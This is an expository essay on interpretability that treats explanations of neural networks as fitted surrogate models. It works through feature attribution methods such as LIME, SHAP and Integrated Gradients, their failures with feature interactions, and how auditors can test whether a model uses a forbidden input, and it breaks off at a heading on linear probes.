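# The surrogate models that interpretability methods implicitly fit

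## What it means for an explanation to fit a surrogate model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The networks behind current chatbots perform billions of multiplications for every word they produce, too many for anyone to follow one by one. Researchers therefore base their explanations on a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network, such as a score for each word of the input or a diagram of a dozen connected parts. Some methods build the surrogate explicitly and others only assume one, but in both cases the explanation can include only what the surrogate can represent.

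### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers at an inner layer for a given input are called activations.

Most of the methods discussed here target the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From there on, every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and these components work by addition: they take the current stream as input and add a vector of their own to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey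 of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

where h(0) is the embedding and Attn(k) is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to MLPs. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

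The sum above is exact, apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation) that Barez and colleagues leave out of the notation. But its terms are not independent, because every later component takes the sum so far as its input. Changing an early term therefore changes the later ones too. A surrogate that treats the terms as separate contributions omits this dependence, and so departs from the network.

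Choosing heads, MLPs or single neurons as the units of analysis is a modelling decision, and it is not obvious that these are the right units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things and that some representations may span several layers.

### Three choices that define a surrogate

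*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis indicated that regions of its brain were responding to human emotions. The paper proposes treating every explanation of a network as a fitted surrogate model, and it describes the fit by three choices.

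The query distribution, μ, is the weighted set of questions on which the surrogate is supposed to agree with the network. A question may be observational (what does the network output on this sentence?) or involve an intervention (what would it output if someone set this activation to zero?). The surrogate class is the set of simpler models that the method can return, such as all linear functions or all subgraphs of the network. The error measure, D, measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the network's. The paper calls the combination of these three components an interpretability task.

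For a candidate surrogate e, the risk is the average error over the queries:

L(e) = E[ D( q(N), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ.

Here N is the network together with the inputs that define the behaviour under study, q(N) is the true answer to question q, and Sₑ(q) is the surrogate's answer. The best explanation is the member of the class with the lowest risk. Its risk is the misfit, which the paper calls residual risk. The task is identifiable if only one member of the class reaches this minimum, ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation of the coordinates. Misfit and identifiability depend on the network and the three choices, so collecting more data on the same queries changes neither.

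A one-variable example shows how much the best surrogate depends on the choice of queries. Let the "network" be y = x², the surrogate class be all straight lines, and the error be squared difference. With inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], the best line is y = 1/3, with slope 0. With inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], the best line is y = x − 1/6, with slope 1. The slopes differ because the intervals have different midpoints. If we write x as the midpoint m plus a deviation u, then x² = m² + 2mu + u². The u² term is symmetric about the midpoint, so it doesn't affect the slope of the best line, which is 2m.

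Someone who saw only the flat line might conclude that x doesn't affect the output, even though the output depends only on x. The zero slope is correct, but it means only that y doesn't tend to rise or fall as x increases over this symmetric range.

The misfit is also larger on the wide interval, at 4/45 (about 0.089), than on the narrow one, at 1/180 (about 0.006). For this curve, it grows with the fourth power of the interval's width. The line fitted on [0, 1] accounts for almost 94% of the variation in y there, which most people would call a good fit, but at x = −1 it predicts −7/6, and the true value is 1.

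*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best-fitting linear coefficients depend on where the inputs lie if and only if the true average response is nonlinear. Two studies with the same variables and the same type of model can therefore report different slopes without contradicting each other. Buja and colleagues also point out that a narrow range of inputs makes a wrong model look right. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a misspecified model as one whose best-fitting parameters depend on where the inputs lie. This suggests a quick check, which is to refit the model on another range of inputs and see whether the parameters change. In work on language models, the researcher's set of prompts corresponds to the range of inputs.

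### How the surrogate gets in

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits its surrogate explicitly. It perturbs an input many times, records the network's output for each variant, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. Sparse autoencoders also involve an explicit fit, in which a researcher trains a second, small network to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses this method is committed to the theory that the network's features are sparse and linear. Because the fit is explicit, researchers can at least check its error.

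To produce a gradient explanation, a researcher computes how fast the output changes with each input and presents the rates as importance scores, without visibly fitting anything. But these rates define a linear model of the network near one point, which is why *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) classes gradient explanations as local linear surrogates. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) makes the claim exact. If a linear function is chosen so that its gradient best matches the network's over random inputs scattered around a point, its gradient becomes the network's ordinary gradient at that point as the scatter shrinks to nothing. For y = x² at x = 0, that gradient is zero, the same misleading zero as before. The paper also proves that a surrogate accurate in one neighbourhood always has some other neighbourhood where its worst error is at least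 as large as the distance between the network and the whole surrogate class. It concludes that looking for the best explanation is futile unless the neighbourhood is specified.

With activation patching, the surrogate enters even later, when someone interprets the result. A researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on another input and records the change in the output. Suppose patching an attention head lowers the logit of the correct answer by 2. That is an exact measurement of the network, with nothing fitted. Someone uses a surrogate when they infer that the head supplies 2 units of the answer whatever the other heads do, or that the computation happens in that head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction. The patching effect is identifiable because the intervention fully specifies it, but the claim that the component is the locus of the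 mechanism is not.

The same problem arises in neuroscience. When experimenters briefly silence a particular song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to show that an intervention's effect depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on what the target does. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components partly compensate for it. Surrogates that the reader adds are in one respect the most awkward kind, because nobody fitted them and so nobody has computed their misfit.

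Sorted by these choices, the main methods look like this.

| Method | Surrogate class | Queries | Error measure | How the surrogate enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Weighted sums of input features | Outputs near one input, or between it and a baseline | Squared error or gradient mismatch | Openly in LIME, tacitly in gradients |
| Linear probe | Linear readouts from activations to a concept | Concept labels over a set of inputs | Classification or regression loss | Openly as a readout; through the reader as a claim about use |
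| Activation patching | One separate effect per component | Output after swapping one activation | None, unless someone also tests combinations | Through the reader |
| Circuit discovery | Subgraphs of the network | Output with the rest of the network disabled | Gap between output distributions | Openly |
| Causal abstraction | High-level algorithms matched to parts of the network | Output after swapping activations between two inputs | Share of wrong predictions | Openly |
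| Sparse autoencoder | Sums of a few learned directions | Activations over a body of text | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty | Openly |
| Replacement model | Copies of the network with sparse parts in place of MLPs | MLP outputs over a body of text | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty | Openly |

### Four ways to go wrong

People tend to call interpretability results "fragile" without distinguishing between different problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures, which is useful because each needs a different fix.

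Estimation error comes from working with a sample. If you fit one line to five random points from the curve y = x² and another line to five new points, the two lines will differ even though the data contain no noise. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two such samples. In interpretability, the variation comes from the choice of prompts, random seeds and settings, and from testing thousands of components without correcting for the number of tests, the same omission that produced apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. More data, repeated runs and standard corrections deal with estimation error.

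More data does not reduce misfit. With ten million points on [−1, 1], the best linear fit would still be a flat line with an error of 4/45. Only a richer class of surrogates would do better, and adding a squared term would reduce the misfit to zero. The paper suggests that the long-running dispute over whether networks represent concepts as directions in activation space could become a measurement of this kind. Researchers would estimate how much error remains in the best explanation that uses only linear features.

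Non-identifiability means that several incompatible surrogates fit equally well. If the example had a second input z that equaled x in all the data, three surrogates would have identical errors on [0, 1]: slope 1 on x and 0 on z, slope 0 on x and 1 on z, and slope 1/2 on each. A preference for few variables eliminates the third but leaves the first two tied. Only inputs on which x and z differ can distinguish those two.

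The paper traces such ties between explanations to two sources. With probes, attribution and sparse autoencoders, the problem is mostly underspecification. The observations are too few or too similar to distinguish among the models that match them, and a smaller surrogate class helps. Ties in ablation and circuit discovery come mostly from overdetermination, where the network contains several routes that are each sufficient to produce the same output, and more varied interventions help. Removing queries never helps, at least when some surrogate answers them all exactly, because fewer queries cannot rule out more candidates. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. That seems right for causal claims, because better statistics can measure the uncertainty within a fit but cannot distinguish between two explanations that the evidence supports equally.

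The remaining failure is to measure one quantity and draw a conclusion about another, which can happen even when the estimate is precise and the fit is unique. One example is concluding from a slope of zero that x is unused. Another is treating a probe's ability to decode a concept from a layer as evidence that the network computes with that concept. Hu and colleagues mention a parallel in human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, although only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Running the same method on a network with random weights exposes many such cases.

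### Objections from realists and explorers

Someone who believes that a trained network runs one particular algorithm may find this too permissive, because researchers should then look for that algorithm rather than choose a surrogate to suit a purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar position. They hold that networks that generalise contain explanations of their own behaviour, in the form of internal computations that researchers can extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. Only the second standard would distinguish two programs that sort a list by different methods but return the same result.

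*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that a realist needs identifiability more than anyone, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. If three algorithms fit the evidence equally well, believing that one of them is real does not reveal which. This is a good reply, and it can be taken further, because explanatory faithfulness is itself an interpretability task. Its queries are about the activations at each layer, its surrogate class is a set of step-by-step algorithms, and someone has to decide how close a match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this, since they say the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes and the precision required.

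The realist complaint is still partly right, because some choices of queries are better than others and the framework gives little guidance on which. A researcher could pick the task on which a favoured explanation does best. The paper admits this and calls only for the researcher to report the choice. Reporting it lets a careful reader spot a weak test but does not make the test stronger.

The other objection is that interpretability is too young for researchers to have to declare a query distribution and an error measure before they start looking, and that this requirement might prevent discoveries. In March 2024, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, argued that early sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and decades passed before it led to anything like a white blood cell count. The discovery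 of chemical spectral lines was also qualitative, and on their account it became properly quantitative only when Bohr saw what the lines revealed about the orbits of electrons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places exploratory work outside its framework because exploration generates hypotheses and the framework tests them. This division is reasonable but not clean, because the framework takes the surrogate class as given, and in this field the class is often in doubt. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, which leaves a good deal of exploration to do before any fitting can start.

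Someone can note a direction in activation space as a curiosity, and others can later cite it as evidence that a model is honest. Exploratory work doesn't have to specify its queries, class of surrogate models or error measure, but once anyone bases a claim on a finding, it is fair to ask what they were.

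## Feature attribution and the additive surrogate

Feature attribution methods score each feature of an input, such as a word, a pixel or a column of a table, by how much it contributed to the output. A bank might use the scores to tell an applicant why their loan was refused, and an auditor might use them to check that the applicant's race didn't affect the decision. Most of these methods use the same surrogate, a weighted sum with one term per feature. A sum like this cannot represent an effect that two features have only in combination, so it can describe a network badly even when every score is correct.

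### How each method fits its sum

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion work by removing features. Let z be a mask, a list with a 1 for every feature kept and a 0 for every feature removed. To remove a word, a researcher might put a blank token in its place. To remove a pixel or a table entry, they might substitute a baseline value such as zero, or values from other examples. The surrogate is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d.

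To explain why a classifier calls a ten-word review positive, LIME fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the review with random words removed. A penalty usually drives the small coefficients to zero, and the remaining coefficients are the explanation.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. If words are added to an empty review one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders. Shapley values are also the coefficients of the linear function with the smallest weighted squared error over all 2^d masks, provided that the coefficients add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026, *PolySHAP*). A mask that keeps k of d features has weight 1/C(d−2, k−1), where C counts combinations.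 With ten words, a mask that keeps one word or nine has weight 1, and a mask that keeps five has weight 1/70. The fit therefore depends heavily on reviews that are almost empty or almost complete. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of masks, because 2^d is usually far too many to evaluate.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input and reports the drop in output. It never removes two features together.

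The gradient methods need inputs that vary continuously, such as pixel brightness or the numbers in a word's embedding. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, measured at the input. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the slopes. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. Gradient × Input uses only the slope at the input.

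Han and colleagues show that all of these methods solve one problem:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here f is the network, x₀ the input to explain and ξ a random perturbation of it. Z is the distribution of the perturbations (the neighbourhood), G is the set of linear functions, and ℓ is the error measure. This is the risk defined earlier, with the queries limited to one input and its perturbed versions. Han and colleagues require the error measure to be zero exactly when the surrogate and the network agree on every perturbed input, except that for gradients the two may differ by a constant.

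| Method | Neighbourhood | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random masks, with more weight near the full input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, with most weight on nearly empty and nearly full inputs | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Squared error on the drop in output |
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous inputs) | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
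| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared gap between gradients |
| Plain gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Squared gap between gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input times a random factor between 0 and 1 | Squared gap between gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input times a factor just below 1 | Squared gap between gradients |

The gradient methods fit a linear function, which has the same slope w everywhere. The best w has the smallest average squared distance from the network's gradients, so it is their mean. With Gaussian noise around x₀, this mean is the SmoothGrad explanation. If the perturbation scales the whole input instead, the chain rule introduces a factor of x₀, and the result is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

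Some well-known methods fall outside the scheme. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produce images that hardly depend on the model they are meant to explain. Methods that report only the size of each gradient cannot recover a negative weight. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation change the rules for passing scores backwards through the layers, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Someone who cares how a network computes its output may want this difference, but agreement with the network's outputs cannot confirm what the scores imply about its interior.

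### Why correct methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction and both be correct, even when the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs. Han and colleagues show that for f(x) = w·x, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights w, while the other five methods they compare return each weight multiplied by the input's value. For example, if a loan model adds 2 points for every year of employment and an applicant has no employment history, the gradient for employment is 2, but LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, with zero as the baseline, all give 0. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the gradient, because it shows how much each additional year of employment would raise the score.

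Methods that only keep or remove a feature also miss whatever happens in between. If the output is sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π, the output is zero both with the feature and without it, however sharply the function varies between those two points.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which guarantees that every explanation does badly in some neighbourhood, has a simple proof. For any explanation g*, a new neighbourhood is built from the straight line between x₀ and the input where the error of g* is greatest. The worst error in this neighbourhood is then the worst error that g* makes anywhere, which is at least the worst error of the best linear function. That minimum is the distance between the network and the class of linear functions. If the network is linear, the distance is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any error. For any other network, it guarantees a failure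 somewhere, possibly on inputs that nobody will use.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues used each method to identify the features that mattered least to a network that predicted life expectancy, then perturbed those features to see whether the output stayed the same. When they set the features to zero, the methods whose perturbations multiply the input (LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input) did best. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. So a benchmark for attribution methods partly measures how closely its perturbations resemble those of each method.

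Whether effects are additive also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds of "positive", starting from even odds. The first word raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but the second raises it only to 0.98, so the effects are additive in log-odds but not in probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes a version of KernelSHAP fitted to log-odds. Across four models, it beat ordinary KernelSHAP when the test measured lost evidence in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but there was no detectable difference when the test used probabilities (p = 0.606). In the same audit, LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP did better than removing one word at a time.

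### Two functions worked by hand

Two functions of two inputs show what an additive surrogate leaves out. For both, the input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

The first function is x₁·x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals 1 at (1, 1), so the gradient scores are 1 and 1. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives 1 and 1. Each method's scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1.

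The Shapley value of x₁ is its average effect over the two orders in which the features can be changed from 0 to 1. Changing x₁ first has no effect because x₂ is still 0, and changing it second raises the output by 1, so x₁ gets ½. By symmetry, x₂ also gets ½. Integrated Gradients averages the partial derivatives along the points (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Both derivatives equal t, so each feature again gets ½.

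The second function is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, and x₂ also gets 0, even though changing either input alone always changes the output.

Occlusion gives each input a score of −1 here. The gradient methods also need the function to be defined between 0 and 1. With the usual extension, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the gradient gives each input −1 and Integrated Gradients gives each 0. With (x₁ − x₂)², which has the same values at all four corners, both methods give 0 for each input.

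| Method | x₁·x₂ | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

R² measures the fit as the share of the output's variation that a surrogate accounts for. It equals 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always predicts the average. For x₁·x₂, the Shapley surrogate predicts ½ when only one input is present, but the true value is 0. Its R² over the four masks is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the best weighted sum with a free constant. For "exactly one", the Shapley surrogate predicts 0 for every mask, so its R² is −1. No weighted sum does better than the constant ½, which has an R² of 0.

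The sum leaves out the interaction. Written as a polynomial, "exactly one" has a coefficient of 1 on each input and −2 on their product. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that a feature's Shapley value is its own coefficient plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Here the two parts cancel, giving 1 + (−2)/2 = 0. Their method, PolySHAP, fits a polynomial with interaction terms and then folds those terms back into single scores in the same way. It needs fewer masks to estimate the Shapley values accurately. This reduces estimation error but not the misfit, because the method still returns the same kind of sum.

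Shapley interaction indices report the interaction terms separately. Several indices exist because the credit for large groups can be divided among smaller ones in more than one way. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the Faithful Shapley Interaction index gives the best surrogate under Shapley weighting with interactions up to a chosen order, such as pairs or triples. Its closed-form solution requires the output on all 2^d masks, about a billion for 30 words. Alternatively, one can keep the single-feature scores and report how much they fail to capture, using the Shapley residuals that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2021.

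### When scores are no better than guessing

The worked functions might be unusual cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about methods that satisfy two conditions. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over a baseline distribution:

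φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet this condition, and people often recommend them partly for that reason.

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) minus the model's average output. Two models can have the same value at x while one rises around x and the other falls. If their outputs far from x are adjusted until their averages match, both models receive the same score, so the score can't show which one rises. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

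The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval around x that the user cares about, and a single training example outside it is enough. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

"No better than random guessing" refers here to the rates of two errors, false alarms and misses, when a user decides from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise the output. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin, fair or biased, has error rates that add up to 1. The theorem is that for any rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method, the worst-case error rates add up to at least 1. A user who knows nothing more about the model therefore has no guarantee of doing better than the coin, but this does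 not imply that SHAP misleads people about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages, for the one-variable models axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

They then tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and observed how the network's output changed. They then tested whether the feature's score could predict if raising the feature would raise the output and, separately, if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP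 and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

SHAP compares an input with a baseline that may be far away, so nobody should expect it to predict the effect of a small change. One could therefore object that these tasks are unfair to SHAP, because the error is in inferring such effects from SHAP values rather than in calculating the values. But people do make this inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

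Their own proposal is to define the task and then query the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the output near x, vary the feature at random and see whether the output moves. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ, then n queries detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, with L = 1, five queries on a single feature give a detection rate of 92%. For ten pixels that could matter in any combination, such as a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 queries for a rate above 90%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and at the same rate 20 pixels would need about 200 million. So direct querying works well for a few named features and cannot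 replace a general search.

### Measured misfit in language models

Language depends on combinations of words, so an additive surrogate should fit language models badly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one by one assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together.

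To measure the misfit, Kang and colleagues fitted several surrogates to the same networks, including one from their own method, SPEX, which adds interaction terms. For each input, they computed R², which they call faithfulness, on 10,000 fresh random masks. A DistilBERT model classified film reviews. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions that required either counting or arithmetic over a paragraph (the DROP dataset) or combining facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). Both models are small by current standards.

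| Task and input length | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
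| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The poor results in the SHAP column show the same effect as the "exactly one" example, on a larger scale. Shapley values have to add up to the output on the full text, and the fit gives little weight to texts with half the words missing. The test consists almost entirely of such texts. Kang and colleagues also point out that Shapley values are not meant to predict masked outputs. Some of the deficit on very long reviews may also be estimation error, since each method had a fixed number of masks. Still, on long reviews, adding up the SHAP scores of the remaining words predicts the model's output without the others far less accurately than always guessing the average.

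The LIME column is more informative about the additive class itself. Kang and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum that counted every mask equally, as the test does, and its R² was nearly the same as LIME's in most groups. About 40% of the variation remained unexplained on long film reviews, and about 60% on short HotpotQA questions.

A shortage of masks could explain part of this gap. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the surrogates more masks, up to about 20,000 for a 300-word review. The additive surrogate used LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets small weights to zero. Its faithfulness rose at first and then levelled off, while a surrogate with interactions kept improving. This plateau is what misfit would produce, because more data can't correct it. Interactions raised faithfulness by roughly 15% to 25%, averaged over four datasets. They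 also helped identify the most important features. Removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those that LASSO selected.

In one case study, the two surrogates led to different advice about what to change in a prompt. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people, and added a last sentence warning that pulling the lever might strain an unstretched muscle. The correct answer was not to pull the lever, but Llama 3.2 3B gave it only 11.8% of the time. In the SHAP scores, the words "pulling" and "lever" did the most harm, while the words around them seemed to help. The SPEX surrogate gave negative scores to many words of the last sentence. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. A single puzzle proves little about the methods in general, but the researchers were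 right to check the attribution with an actual deletion.

### What the richer surrogates assume

A surrogate with every possible interaction fits perfectly and explains nothing, since it needs as many coefficients as there are masks. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the output as a sum of parity terms, each of which changes sign according to whether an odd or even number of features in some group are present:

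f(z) = Σ F(T)·(−1)^(number of features of T present in z), summed over groups T.

In this notation, "exactly one of the two" needs only a constant and one term for the pair, while the product x₁·x₂ needs all four possible terms. "Exactly one of the two" is therefore simpler for SPEX, even though no weighted sum can capture it, and whether a network counts as sparse depends on the notation.

SPEX finds the important groups without trying them all by using techniques from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. It picks the masks so that each large term produces its own pattern of sign changes in the outputs, and then decodes the patterns. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it selected about 82 terms on average. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the network's output isn't sparse in this sense.

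ProxySPEX also assumes that interactions form a hierarchy, in which a group matters only if most of its smaller subgroups do too. It trains a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, to predict the network's outputs on masked inputs. It then extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest, of which about 200 are usually enough. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many network runs as SPEX. To support the hierarchy assumption, Butler and colleagues examined the largest interactions in each of 20 inputs from two tasks. On average, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important. But they measured this on surrogates fitted by SPEX, so an interaction that SPEX missed could not count against the hierarchy.

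A function that depends on whether exactly one of two features is present breaks the hierarchy, because it has a pair term but no single-feature terms. A decision tree splits on whichever feature reduces the error most, and here neither feature reduces it alone. Butler and colleagues found that the trees did poorly in simulations with five-feature terms and no smaller ones. They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads and found that interactions mattered there too.

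Two later papers report much closer fits with a surrogate built from a few interactions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a surrogate using the largest 3% to 5% of interactions matched a language model's output on every masked version of an input with minimal error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports errors close to zero in a similar check on 20 inputs. Ten input units have 1,024 possible interactions, so 3% is about 30 terms. Checking every mask is feasible only for inputs with few units, because each extra unit doubles the number of masks. The two results are therefore compatible with the SPEX figures for long documents, where even the richer surrogate left 30% to 50% of the variation unexplained.

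### Ruling out a forbidden input

A low additive score does not show that a feature has no influence on a model. The score may be zero because the feature's effects cancel, as they can when the output depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, or because the baseline happened to give the right average. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a low score to show that a model ignores race, or that a medical classifier ignores a hospital's watermark.

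Auditors often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with a low average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that even a zero average doesn't make a feature safe to discard. In its counterexample, the model is a function of two features and the data lie in a ring. The first feature clearly affects the output, yet its SHAP score is exactly zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP mixes feature values from different examples and so evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data. Whoever controls the model's behaviour on those combinations can control the scores. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

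Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose a repair, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the explained examples include the artificial combinations. They prove that a feature's SHAP score is zero on all such combinations if and only if the model does not depend on that feature there. A version for scores that are small on average holds for KernelSHAP, even when it estimates the true Shapley values badly. For tables, shuffling takes little computation and is worth doing. It suits text less well, because shuffling the words at each position across documents produces nonsense, and an auditor would learn how the model behaves on nonsense.

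Correlated features cause a separate problem. If postcode and race carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on postcode and an equally accurate one on race, and retraining can switch which feature a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, in a proof formally checked in Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning it orders every pair. Averaging scores over many trained models restores stability by treating the correlated features as equals. An auditor can then tell that the group matters, but not which feature in it a particular model uses.

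Some versions of SHAP can also give a large score to a feature that the model never reads, because they fill in missing features from their correlations with the ones that remain. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers that show this.

The difficulty remains when attribution moves from words to a network's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored the latents of a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and compared the scores with the effects of removing or amplifying each latent. Scores for individual examples predicted the direction of the effect better than scores averaged over the dataset. Their apparent advantage in ranking importance came from how active each latent was. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods should not replace a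 causal test.

When the auditor can specify a forbidden input, the causal test is often simple. The auditor changes the applicant's name or the watermark, keeps everything else the same, and compares the outputs. One clear difference proves that the input has an effect. Finding no difference rules out an effect only in the contexts tested, and the auditor needs to vary those contexts because the input's effect can depend on other inputs. For example, a model might respond to an applicant's name only in borderline applications, and no number of tests on strong applications would reveal this.

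## What a linear probe assumes about a representation

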